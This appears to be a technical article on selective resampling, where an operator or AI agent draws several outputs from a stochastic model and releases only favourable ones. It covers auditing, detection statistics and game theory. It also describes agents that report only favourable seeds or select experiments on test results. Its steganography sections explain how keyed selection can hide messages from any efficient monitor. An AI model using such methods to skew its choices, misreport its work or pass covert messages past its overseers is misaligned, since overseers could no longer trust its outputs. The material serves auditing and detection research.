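# Selective Resampling: Releasing Only Favourable Outputs of an Honest Stochastic Model

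## An honest model, many draws and one released answer

Selective resampling means asking a stochastic AI model, one whose answers vary from run to run, for several outputs and releasing only one that suits whoever is asking. The model is unaltered and could have given any released output on an honest first try, so checking a single output against the model reveals nothing wrong. Designers of blockchains (ledgers maintained jointly by many computers whose operators don't trust one another) call the same attack grinding, which means trying many values of some free choice until the resulting randomness is favourable.

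Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent, a language model that picks a supplier for each order. The company has told its customers which model it uses and that, on a certain kind of order, the model names supplier A with probability 0.2, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.3. The company has a private reason to prefer A, perhaps a commission. For each such order, it asks the model up to ten times, releases the first answer that names A and deletes the others. If none of the ten names A, it releases the tenth. Customers now get A on about 89 orders in 100 instead of 20, even though every released answer came from the declared model.

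A stochastic policy is a rule that gives a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y for each input x. The reference policy is the stochastic policy that an agent or operator has declared and that others judge its conduct against; here it is the distribution (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). A draw is one complete output sampled from the model for a given input. An honest operator makes one draw and releases it. The operator in the example makes draws y₁, y₂ and so on, up to a grinding budget of n = 10, the most draws it can make before it must release something. It then picks the draw to release using a selection rule, which is a test or score. Selective resampling is making several draws and releasing one chosen by a rule that is not part of the reference policy, and most of the hard cases depend on whether the rule is part of that policy.

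### How a seed becomes an answer

For each position in the text, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A separate sampling routine then uses the logits to choose one token. Most current serving software does this with the Gumbel-max method, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a provider ran the model it advertises.

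The method starts from a seed, a short value from which a pseudorandom generator derives all the random numbers it needs. For each token i the generator produces a number uᵢ between 0 and 1, and the routine converts it into noise gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ). It then adds T·gᵢ to the logit ℓᵢ, where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is, and emits the token with the highest total. Suppose the three supplier names are single tokens, the temperature is 1 and the logits are the natural logarithms of the declared probabilities. Two seeds might then give the following:

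| Supplier | Probability | Logit | Noise, seed 1 | Total, seed 1 | Noise, seed 2 | Total, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.087 | −1.522 | 2.250 | **0.641** |
| B | 0.5 | −0.693 | 1.031 | **0.338** | −0.049 | −0.742 |
| C | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.514 | −0.690 | 0.672 | −0.532 |

Seed 1 yields supplier B and seed 2 yields supplier A. The logits are the same in both runs, and so is the code.

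Token i has the highest total with probability pᵢ. To see why, let Eᵢ = −ln uᵢ, which follows an exponential distribution with rate 1. The total for token i is then ln pᵢ − ln Eᵢ, so the token with the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ has the highest total. Each Eᵢ/pᵢ behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ. The chance that event i comes first is pᵢ divided by the sum of the rates, which is pᵢ because the rates sum to 1. About one seed in five therefore leads to A. An operator who can try seeds freely will usually find one quickly, and no one can tell from the arithmetic that seed 2 was the second attempt.

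A real answer has many tokens, but the same generator supplies the noise for all of them, so a single seed nearly determines the whole text. The logits shift slightly between runs, because computers round off numbers and the order in which a graphics processor adds them varies with the load on the server. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one input, run 1,000 times with no random sampling, gave 80 different outputs. They also find that more than 98% of tokens still match exactly when the provider and the checker share a seed.

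### Replay auditing

Rerunning a machine's program to check its behaviour is an old idea in distributed computing. The standard reference, *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), describes a system for networks whose computers, or nodes, belong to different owners. Each node logs the messages it sends and receives and its program's inputs and outputs. Every log entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. The node signs these hashes and sends them to the nodes it communicates with. If it later edits an old entry, the log's hashes no longer match the ones it signed.

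Other nodes act as witnesses. A witness fetches the recent part of the log, starts a trusted copy of the program (the reference implementation) from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones. Any discrepancy is proof of a fault, and third parties can check the proof themselves. In one experiment, three nodes of an email system worked together to censor a stored object by replying that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply.

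All of this assumes, as Haeberlen and colleagues state, that a correct node is deterministic, so the same state and inputs always give the same outputs. A stochastic policy violates this assumption. If an auditor re-runs the honest purchasing agent with a fresh seed and requires the same supplier, the two answers agree with probability 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.38, so the auditor would accuse an honest operator on 62% of orders. If the outputs were long texts instead of one of three names, almost every honest answer would fail this check. The auditor could instead accept anything the model might have produced, but then the operator who drew ten times would pass on every order.

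One compromise is to accept answers that are close enough. In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, Alimoğlu (2026) notes that exact matching rejects legitimate re-runs of any step that is random by design. He proposes re-running the step several times and comparing the median distance in meaning with a threshold. On a question-answering task, a calibrated threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest reproductions and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But when an attacker fabricated an answer to the same question, the fixed threshold accepted it in 27 of 29 trials with five re-runs each.

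The approach suits tasks where only the wording of the answer varies. It suits the purchasing agent poorly because the agent's choice of supplier varies too. With five re-runs and a threshold strict enough to distinguish between suppliers, an honest answer of A passes only if at least three re-runs also name A, which happens about 6% of the time. A looser threshold would accept every supplier.

For programs that use random numbers, Haeberlen and colleagues instead propose storing the seed with the saved state, so that the replay generates the same sequence. This restores the comparison. An auditor who receives seed 2 computes the totals in the table, gets A and finds that the log is in order. The auditor has confirmed that A follows from seed 2 but can't tell whether the operator tried seed 1 first. Each of the ten draws would have passed the same audit with its own seed attached. Backes,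 Druschel and colleagues (2009), in *CSAR*, a later system for making random choices accountable, point out that a node free to pick new seeds can pick them strategically.

Haeberlen and colleagues describe two limits of their own system that also apply here. First, an auditor who relies on messages can detect only faults that affect a message, and an operator can delete a draw on its own machine without sending one. Second, a participant can follow the rules of a protocol while defeating their purpose. In their example, members of a shared storage service declare how much space they contribute. If the rules permit a contribution of zero, no audit can expose a member who contributes nothing, because that member has broken no rule. A reference policy that specifies the model and the probabilities but doesn't specify where the seed comes from has the same sort of gap.

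### Changing the model, changing the sampler, or changing neither

An operator who wants more orders to go to supplier A could alter the model, for instance by training it further until A's logit rises. It could instead alter the sampler. Adding 1.39 to A's total before the comparison multiplies A's odds by four and raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.5. It could also draw several answers without changing either the model or the sampler, and choose which to release. Only this last method is selective resampling, and the distinction matters because good tests exist for the other two.

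In the main test in *DiFR*, the checker takes the provider's text, computes the logits with a trusted copy of the model, regenerates the noise from the shared seed and measures, at each position, how far the provider's token scores below the token that should have won. The gap is zero when the two tokens match. If the purchasing company reported seed 1 and released A, the gap would be 0.338 − (−1.522) = 1.860, far more than rounding would normally cause. By averaging such gaps, the test detected with almost perfect accuracy, within about 300 tokens, that a provider had compressed its model to 4-bit precision.

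Changes to the sampler are also detectable, though not always as easily. Karvonen and colleagues tested a temperature of 1.1 instead of the declared 1.0, a wrong seed, and a deliberate bug that made the sampler ignore the logits on 1% of tokens. Detecting the wrong seed took a few hundred tokens. Detecting the small temperature change took a few thousand, and for one of the three models, their default score could not reliably distinguish it from honest variation when they pooled runs from different kinds of hardware. More data or closely matched hardware can improve the sensitivity of these tests.

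More data of that kind does not help against an operator that chooses among draws. If the operator reports seed 2 with answer A, the gap is zero, and it will be zero on later orders too. Karvonen and colleagues correctly argue that a shared seed leaves a provider almost no room to deviate, but this holds only if someone other than the provider fixes the seed. They ask providers to let customers specify a seed for each request. An operator that picks its own seed can still select among outputs, even though the test constrains how it samples each one.

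Testing the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its logits, helps even less here. Such a test can confirm that a text and a set of activations match, but not how the provider obtained the text. Karvonen and colleagues observe that a provider could write any text it liked and then compute matching activations for it. The remaining option is to compare the frequencies across many released answers with the declared ones, since 89 orders in 100 is far from 20.

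### Declared and undeclared retries

Many systems discard draws for legitimate reasons. A safety filter blocks a harmful answer and triggers another draw. A program that needs its answer in a fixed format tries again when a bracket is missing.

The clearest example of open resampling is the scheme in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026). One model generates an answer, and several independent checkers, also language models, vote on it. If too few approve, the system discards the answer and generates another, repeating until one passes. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the generator gave in or otherwise erred in 62 of 100 trial runs. With six checkers and a threshold of four approvals, the system generated 2,405 answers to get 1,000 accepted ones, of which 15.6%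 were wrong. In another test, with a customer-service bot that had to keep a password secret, the system discarded 137 of 1,137 answers. Of the replies it released, 3.2% were unsafe, compared with 22% in a sample without checkers.

The mathematics of such a filter is identical to that of the cheating operator. Let a(y) be the probability that answer y passes the check. If the system retries until something passes, it releases y with probability

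π(y) a(y) / Σ π(y′) a(y′),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. A filter that blocks supplier C because of trade sanctions has a(C) = 0 and a(A) = a(B) = 1, and it moves A from 0.2 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A "filter" that passes only A moves it to 1. No formal property of the procedure separates the two cases. What separates them is whether the operator declared the check. If it did, the reference policy is the filtered distribution, and discarding a draw is a way of following that policy. If it declared the plain distribution (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), then even the sanctions filter is a deviation, however good the reason for it.

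The declaration therefore has to be specific. A notice that the company "may regenerate answers to improve quality" is compatible with nearly any selection rule, so customers could not derive a probability for supplier A from it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, describes its automated judge more specifically. The judge examines each record three times, and at least two valid votes must agree before a yes or no verdict counts. Failed requests and wrongly formatted replies trigger a retry, and if no valid judgment arrives, the outcome is recorded as a separate error. A reader can tell from this which draws the procedure discards and what happens when retrying fails. A full declaration would also state the maximum number of tries.

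Even a format check can change the probabilities unless every answer is equally likely to fail it. Suppose the model always writes A's name correctly but garbles the longer names of B and C half the time. Retrying until the format is right then raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, even if nobody intended to favour A. Retrying after a network failure doesn't have this effect, because a failed connection has nothing to do with which supplier the model named. But an operator can delete six answers naming B and blame time-outs for all six, and the released answer alone would not reveal the deletions.

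### Who does the choosing

In the example, the selector is the operator, which controls the servers and can wrap the model in a few lines of code that rerun it until A appears. The model need not take part and may contain no trace of the selection. An AI agent with tools can also be the selector. It can call a model again, start a copy of itself with the same question, or repeat a computation with a new seed, and then pass on the result it prefers.

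An agent that lists three suppliers in its reasoning, weighs them and settles on A has made one draw, because the deliberation is part of the output that the model sampled and the reference policy already accounts for it. Selection begins when something outside that output compares several complete outputs and drops some of them.

Research agents already do something close to this, with experimental runs instead of answers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined systems that carry out machine-learning research on their own. One of them, Agent Laboratory, scores candidate experiments with access to their training, validation and test results, and keeps the one with the highest score. Over 200 trials on 20 research projects, it strongly favoured candidates with the best results, including test results. Researchers hold test data back for a single final measurement, so using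 it to choose a method makes that method look better than it is. The selection rule was part of the system's design, so nobody had to instruct the agent to deceive. The practice becomes selective resampling, or a near relative, if the published write-up presents the chosen run as the only one.

Benchmark designers have started to look for this. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests agents on open scientific problems, and its checklist for detecting cheating on a plasma-physics task includes whether the agent reported every random seed it ran or only the favourable ones. The grader can check this because the task leaves behind files and run histories. A customer who receives the name of one supplier has no such records.

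### Tools for fixing and recording chance

Cryptographers have several methods that prevent a party from making choices of this kind, or at least leave evidence when it does.

A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that fixes a secret choice without revealing it. The purchasing company could publish the hash of a seed before an order arrives and disclose the seed afterwards, so that anyone could check that the two match. Designers often mix in a nonce, a value used only once, to make each computation distinct. A commitment does not force the company to disclose the seed, so the company could still refuse after seeing an unfavourable result, which is called withholding.

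A verifiable random function (VRF) is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Each output comes with a proof that the key's holder computed it correctly. There is only one valid output for a given key and input, so a company that used a VRF to derive its seed from the order number could not get a different seed from the same key and order number.

A randomness beacon is a public service or protocol that publishes fresh random values at set times. An operator that must use the value published at noon as its seed cannot choose the seed itself, provided it cannot influence the beacon or change the order after noon.

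A tamper-evident log is an append-only record that lets others detect whether an entry was later changed or removed. PeerReview, for example, uses a chain of signed hashes. Such a log protects only recorded entries, so a draw that the operator never logged leaves no gap in the chain.

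## Mathematical results on choosing among n draws

The need for such tools depends on how much an operator gains by choosing among draws and how easily outsiders could detect this selection from the released answers alone. The supplier example is simple enough to calculate both exactly.

### What a budget buys

Suppose the operator wants an event that has probability p under the reference policy, such as an answer that names A. One draw misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

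1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For supplier A, where p = 0.2, this gives 0.36 with two draws, 0.67 with five and 0.89 with ten.

An operator that keeps drawing until it succeeds needs 1/p draws on average, which is five for A. If it gives up after n draws, the average is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p. At n = 10, the company pays for about 4.5 model runs per order instead of one, and A's share more than quadruples.

Rarer outputs take more draws to obtain. If the model gives some answer on average once in 1,000 draws, ten draws produce it at least once about 1% of the time, and 1,000 draws about 63% of the time. If p is the answer's probability on each draw and np is well below 1, the chance of getting it in n draws is roughly np, so doubling n roughly doubles the chance.

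### No rule gains more than a factor of n

A cleverer selection rule can't beat this. Whatever rule the operator uses, the output it releases is one of its n draws, so it can release y only if at least one draw came out as y. Each draw does so with probability π(y). The union bound states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If q(y) is the probability that the operator releases y, then

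q(y) ≤ 1 − (1 − π(y))ⁿ ≤ n·π(y).

The proof assumes nothing about the rule, which may be random, use secret information and depend on earlier orders. It covers an operator that stops early, because stopping early amounts to making all n draws and ignoring the later ones. It also holds for any set of outputs, such as all texts that recommend A, however worded.

Cryptographers usually express this in bits. The min-entropy of a distribution is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely output, so it measures how hard the output is to guess in one try. Since selection multiplies each probability by at most n, it lowers the min-entropy by at most log₂ n bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten draws and 20 for a million. If an honest output has 128 bits of min-entropy, the output an operator selects from a million draws still has at least 108, and the operator has no realistic chance of forcing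 one particular output. Designers of randomness beacons rely on such bounds.

The bound is nearly useless for the choice of supplier. The most likely supplier, B, has probability 0.5, so the honest min-entropy is only 1 bit, and allowing just two draws makes the guarantee empty. Selection generally gives an operator a lot of control over a choice among a few options but very little over a long random string.

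The bound limits only how far a probability can rise, and preventing an unwanted output is often much easier than obtaining a particular desired one. An operator can avoid releasing an output y unless all n draws produce it, which happens with probability π(y)ⁿ. Ten draws can reduce the probability of B from 0.5 to about 0.001, a factor of 512, whereas no rule could raise any output's probability by more than a factor of ten.

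### Best-of-n and its divergence

The most studied selection rule is best-of-n, in which the operator scores all n draws and releases the one with the highest score. AI developers use it openly to improve answers. They usually measure how far it moves a model from its reference policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(q‖π) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/π(y)),

which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

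Many papers give the divergence of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation ranks each output by the probability u that an honest draw scores lower. If each individual output is very unlikely, the rank of an honest draw is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

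Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general an upper bound on the true divergence. If no output has probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1, so that the n draws almost never repeat, and it becomes exact as δ approaches 0. It can be far too high when the best output is likely. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at around 20 draws with the model Gemma 9B and prompts like "What is the capital of France?"

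The upper bound also applies to other selection rules. If the honest model produces an output in a given set with probability p, no rule for choosing among n draws can raise that probability above 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When each individual output is very unlikely, best-of-n reaches this maximum for every set of top-ranked outputs, so no other rule can produce a distribution further from the reference policy.

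Later work has kept the expression as a bound. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) states assumptions behind it and adds a looser bound for a soft version, which favours high scores without always taking the highest. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the original expression to connect best-of-n with reinforcement learning that penalises divergence from the reference policy. Such training ideally produces a distribution proportional to π(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. In Beirami and colleagues' small examples, best-of-n traded off divergence against success about as well as the best possible policy. An operator can therefore get much of the effect of retraining by selecting among outputs, without changing the model.

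Beirami and colleagues also show that the selected output beats a fresh honest draw on the operator's own score at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 91% for ten draws. This is because the fresh draw is as likely as any of the other n draws to score highest.

If an operator redraws without limit until it succeeds, the divergence is ln(1/p), or 1.61 for supplier A. Beirami and colleagues found a way to estimate this from the number of tries, M. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), taken as zero when M = 1, equals the divergence on average. An auditor with only an accurate count of tries for each order could therefore estimate the divergence without knowing any of the model's probabilities.

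### How evidence accumulates

A customer who receives one order naming A learns very little about whether the company is selecting its outputs. A company that draws up to ten times in search of A sends that answer with probability 0.893, while an honest company sends it with probability 0.2, so the answer multiplies the odds of selection by about 4.5. By the n-fold bound, no single output can multiply those odds by more than n. If the customer thought beforehand that one company in 1,000 cheats this way, the odds after one such order are still more than 200 to 1 that the company is honest.

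Evidence from separate orders multiplies. Each further A multiplies the odds by 4.5, and each B or C divides them by about 7.5. If the company is selecting, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by D(q‖π) per order, so the customer needs about ln(1000)/D(q‖π) orders for evidence of 1,000 to 1. Since ln(1000) is about 6.9, the supplier example gives these figures:

| Budget n | Share of A | Average draws per order | Divergence | Upper bound ln n − (n − 1)/n | Orders for 1,000-to-1 evidence |
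|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 0.069 | 0.193 | about 100 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 3.4 | 0.523 | 0.809 | about 13 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 1.120 | 1.403 | about 6 |

The test is quick, and it is fair to the company because an honest one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever producing a ratio that high, however long the customer keeps counting.

These figures apply only if the customer knows the reference probabilities and suspects the right event. A customer with 1,000 equally plausible suspicions ("they favour A", "they avoid C on Fridays") should require a ratio of a million to one for any single suspicion before treating it as 1,000-to-1 evidence, which doubles the number of orders needed. A customer who doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate them, for instance by sampling the model independently and applying a two-sample or rank test, which takes even more data.

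### Selecting only on the orders that matter

A company that earns a commission can select on only some orders. Suppose it makes up to ten draws on the largest 1% of orders and one honest draw on the rest. A's overall share then rises from 20% to 20.7%. If the customer can't tell which orders were the largest and has to pool them all, they need about 46,000 orders to get 1,000-to-1 evidence of selection. If the company selects on 10% of orders, the customer needs about 500.

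Selecting on only a fraction f of orders makes the shift f times as large. The evidence per order is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so the number of orders needed grows like 1/f². A customer who knows which orders were large can ignore the others and needs only six large ones. If one order in 100 is large, six arrive within about 600 orders, which is about 1/75 of the number needed without that knowledge.

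Many real decisions are made too rarely for frequency counts to reveal resampling. A company that places ten very large orders a year, and draws only twice on each, would take ten years to produce the evidence in the first row of the table, even if its customer counted only those orders. The company could also steer small orders away from A to keep the overall frequency at 20%. Game theorists have studied this kind of deviation.

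### Selecting with a secret key

In all these cases, selection makes some event, such as "a large order went to A", more frequent, and an outsider could in principle count how often it happens. But cryptographers have shown that if the selection rule depends on a secret key, the released outputs can be indistinguishable from honest ones to any computationally bounded observer without the key, however many outputs the observer collects.

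The result comes from steganography, the study of hiding the existence of a message. In the standard setting, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will punish them if one looks unusual. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), modelled innocent correspondence as a probability distribution that Alice can sample from, and proved that she can hide messages in it by choosing which samples to send.

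Their tool is a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs no efficient program can distinguish from coin flips without the key. The simplest version is in Hopper, von Ahn and Langford's 2009 journal edition. Alice and Bob share a key and a counter that never repeats. To send one hidden bit, Alice draws a letter and computes its label, the one-bit output of the pseudorandom function on the counter and the letter. If the label equals the hidden bit, she sends the letter. Otherwise she draws a second letter and sends that one, whatever its label. Bob computes the labels of the letters he receives. Because the second letter's label may not match the hidden bit, Alice sends each bit several times and Bob takes the majority.

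To see why the warden learns nothing, suppose first that the labels were true coin flips. Alice's first draw is the letter d with probability π(d), and she keeps it half the time. In the other half of cases she sends the second draw, which is d with probability π(d). The total is

½·π(d) + ½·π(d) = π(d),

exactly the honest probability. Alice has made two draws and released one by a hidden rule, and the distribution of her letters has not moved at all.

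Alice's labels are in fact pseudorandom, so the proof needs one more step. Suppose a warden could distinguish her letters from honest ones. Someone could then run this warden against a copy of Alice whose labels came from either the pseudorandom function or real coin flips, without knowing which. The warden would see honest letters if the labels came from coin flips and Alice's selected letters if they came from the function, so its verdict would reveal the source and break the pseudorandom function. Hopper and colleagues show that the warden's advantage over guessing is at most the best advantage that a program with similar running time can achieve in distinguishing the function from coin flips. This holds even if the warden knows the honest distribution and Alice's algorithm, and chooses the hidden message.

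By the theorem, a company that used two draws and a secret key in this way would still name suppliers A, B and C on 20%, 50% and 30% of orders, so A would gain no orders. The label of the released name would match the hidden bit with probability ½ + ¼·Pr(two draws differ), which is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.655, compared with 0.5 for an honest company. The list of suppliers would therefore carry a faint message to anyone with the key.

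### The randomness that the proofs require

The two-draw rule hides the selection for any honest distribution. Randomness in the letters affects only whether the message gets through. If the model always gives the same answer, both draws are identical and the label is right only half the time.

With more than two draws, the hiding also depends on randomness. In the 2002 construction, Alice redraws up to k times, where k is the length of the key in bits, and the theorem requires each block of her correspondence to have more than 1 bit of min-entropy. The proof treats the output as exactly honest when the labels come from a random function. This requires the labels of successive draws to be independent, but a letter drawn twice gets the same label both times. The supplier example, which has exactly 1 bit of min-entropy, shows the effect. If the company kept redrawing until the label matched,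 B would fall from 50% to about 42% of orders, while A would rise to 26% and C to 32%, which a customer could detect by counting orders.

The 2009 edition deals with this problem by including in each label's input the number of times the same letter has already come up, so that repeats get fresh labels. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) likewise describes rejection sampling as indistinguishable provided it is properly implemented and the function is truly random. Hopper and colleagues add that Alice's source of letters must give independent draws. A human asked to write the same letter again may not produce an independent draw, but a language model can easily do so with a new seed.

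They also prove that if Alice's scheme works for every kind of correspondence and makes at most t draws, it can hide at most about log₂ t bits in each block. This matches the min-entropy bound, and both hold because n draws offer a choice among at most n outputs. Ten draws can hide at most about 3.3 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of draws needed.

Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, applied the idea to software that leaks its users' keys. In what they call an algorithm-substitution attack, an agency secretly replaces the encryption program on many computers. Ordinary encryption picks fresh random values, called coins, for each message. The replacement program picks only coins for which a secret keyed function of the encrypted message equals the next bit of the user's key. After seeing as many encrypted messages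 as the key has bits, the agency can read off the whole key.

The users in this model have much more knowledge and control than Alice's warden. They know their own keys, choose what to encrypt and can run any efficient test on the results. They lack only the agency's key. If the encryption can use d different coin values and the users examine q encrypted messages, their advantage over guessing is at most q/2ᵈ plus the advantage of breaking the pseudorandom function. The first term comes from the small chance that none of the d values yields the wanted bit. With seven random bits, d = 128, and the first term is less than 10⁻³² for a million messages. The theorem requires that the encryption is randomised, that it keeps no memory between messages, and that different coins give different encrypted messages.

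Bellare and colleagues also found a case where the attack is impossible. If the receiver accepts only one encrypted form of each message at each point in the conversation, a replacement program whose output still decrypts correctly can produce only that form. The agency's advantage in telling the replacement program from the real one is then exactly zero. They call the general problem the danger of choice. Later papers qualify this reassurance. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, argue that the original analysis relies on an implicit assumption that severely restricts the attacker, and that weakening it even slightly matters. Colombo and Vizár (2025) proved that no symmetric encryption scheme alone withstands an attacker who combines substituted software with the theft of keys. For an AI operator, the nearest equivalent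 of a unique encrypted form is a seed that someone else has fixed.

The proof closest to selective resampling of a language model concerns watermarks, hidden marks that let a provider recognise its own model's text. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) begins with a scheme that redraws whole responses. The provider draws a response and computes its empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives exactly that response. If the empirical entropy is at most 6λ bits, where λ is a security parameter that sets how hard the scheme is to break, the provider releases the response unchanged. Otherwise, the provider redraws until it finds a response above that threshold whose secret b-bit label is all zeros. This takes 1 + 2ᵇ draws on average.

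The threshold prevents the repeats that distort the supplier frequencies. A tester with up to 2^λ queries causes at most about 2^(2λ) draws, and the scheme ensures that each response eligible for marking has probability at most about 2^(−5λ). Such a response therefore almost never appears twice, and each label behaves like a fresh set of coin flips. Discarding responses based on coin flips unrelated to their content does not change their distribution.

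With λ = 128, a common choice in cryptography, the threshold is 768 bits. The name of supplier A carries 2.3 bits, so this scheme would not change any purchasing decision. A text with one bit of entropy per token would need more than 768 tokens. The scheme also needs many draws, 1,025 on average with b = 10. At that setting, about one unrelated text in 1,024 passes as marked, and the proof holds only for short labels. The main scheme of Christ and colleagues needs no redrawing, because the secret key generates the random numbers that the sampler uses. The key holder can detect its mark once the text has enough empirical entropy. The amount required grows with λ and with the square root of the text's length.

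Any such mark needs some randomness in the model's output. If a prompt has only one correct response under the model, any change to that response is visible. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) also requires some entropy for a mark to be both undetectable and hard to remove, and guarantees robustness only for outputs with a long enough stretch of sufficiently random tokens.

All three lines of work also depend on the key staying secret and on the observer having limited computing power. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography exists only if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most modern cryptography already assumes they exist. Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* gives a public-key version that doesn't require the sender and receiver to share a secret in advance, but it too is secure only against observers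 with limited computing power.

### Three senses of "undetectable"

In the weakest sense, all selective resampling is undetectable in one output. Watermarking researchers use a stricter condition. In their survey *SoK*, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) call a watermark distortion-free if a single response, averaged over the random choice of key, follows the model's own distribution or comes so close that no efficient test can tell the difference. A company that resamples to get A fails this condition, because its next answer names A with probability 0.89.

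Passing it still doesn't guarantee much about several outputs together. Suppose the company picked one seed fairly at random and reused it for a hundred identical orders. Any single order would go to A, B or C with the right probabilities, but all hundred would go to the same supplier. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a watermark that makes an image model produce only excellent pictures of dogs, a bias that appears only when someone looks at more than one picture.

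An observer cannot detect selection from overall frequencies if they match the declared probabilities. Counting by order size can reveal selection that a count of all orders misses, such as when a company favours A on large orders and avoids it on small ones. Overall frequencies also don't show patterns over time, such as whether A tends to follow B.

The strongest sense covers every efficient test. In the definition of Christ and colleagues, a tester may put any prompts to the system, adapt later prompts to earlier answers and compare the results with the honest model. Selection may change the probability that the tester raises an alarm only by an amount that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) defines the one-query and many-query conditions separately. *Reject and Report* (2026) proves the many-query condition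 for a watermark on image models, assuming its encryption and pseudorandom generator are secure.

Zhao and colleagues note that nobody can achieve the strongest sense against observers with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could try every possible key and find the one that fits.

### Which goals can stay hidden

If no efficient test can detect a scheme, the scheme cannot noticeably change any efficiently computable measure of the outputs, because anyone could use that measure as a test. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to show that undetectable watermarks don't harm quality. It also limits what a dishonest operator can do undetected, because the share of orders that go to A, the average price paid, the number of favourable reviews and the rate at which an agent approves loans are all easy to compute. If an operator selects outputs to raise one of these, the shift is visible,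 at least to an observer who has the relevant outputs and knows the reference probabilities. Christ and colleagues likewise reject simple watermarks that favour half of the vocabulary, because a significant difference in how often some property holds is observable.

An operator can hide selection in the strongest sense if only someone with the key can tell whether it succeeded. Such selection lets the operator mark its texts, leak a secret or pass instructions to an accomplice. *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extended the undetectable watermark to carry any hidden message in a model's responses. Tests on the model's answers won't find the damage, because it comes from what the recipient does with the message.

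Selection based on facts the observer doesn't know falls between these cases. Selection on large orders is hard to find if the customer doesn't know which orders were large, but only until the customer sees the invoices. A secret key can also leak. In the two-draw supplier example, an investigator who obtained the key and knew the hidden bits would need about 140 orders to get 1,000-to-1 evidence that the labels matched too often.

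A visible shift may also be too small to find in practice. Establishing at 1,000 to 1 that A's share has risen from 20% to 21% takes about 22,000 orders, which would take a customer with 300 orders a year more than 70 years. A cryptographer would still call this selection detectable, because the number of orders needed grows only with the inverse square of the shift.

The indistinguishability proofs cover only the outputs. Bellare and colleagues explicitly leave timing out of their formal model. A company that averages 4.5 draws per order either answers more slowly or uses extra hardware to run several copies of the model at once. If it rents the model from another firm, that firm's bill lists the additional calls.

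## Game-theoretic results on randomisation that others cannot observe

A company that declares a stochastic policy promises to choose at random in stated proportions, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The promise is hard to keep because others see the company's action but not the probabilities behind it. Every action in the declared mix is allowed, so the company can take its favourite each time and no single action will prove a breach. Selective resampling is one way to do this.

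### A promise that breaks down in one round

Suppose an order can go only to supplier A or supplier B, and the company promises to name each one half the time. Before seeing the name, the customer decides whether to accept it or pay for an independent check. Each cell below lists the company's payoff first and the customer's second.

| | Customer accepts | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company names A | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
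| Company names B | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990), which uses them in an abstract game with a third option for the second player.

If the company keeps its promise, the customer earns 1 on average by either accepting or checking, and so is willing to accept. The company then earns 3 per order. But when the customer accepts, the company earns 4 from naming A and only 2 from naming B, so it does better by naming A every time. A customer who foresees this will check. If the customer checks, the company prefers to name B, which makes accepting worthwhile again.

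In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, the company names each supplier half the time and the customer accepts one time in three. The company then earns 4/3 on average whichever supplier it names, so it has no reason to favour either. It would earn 3, more than twice as much, if customers could trust its promise.

### Making the company indifferent

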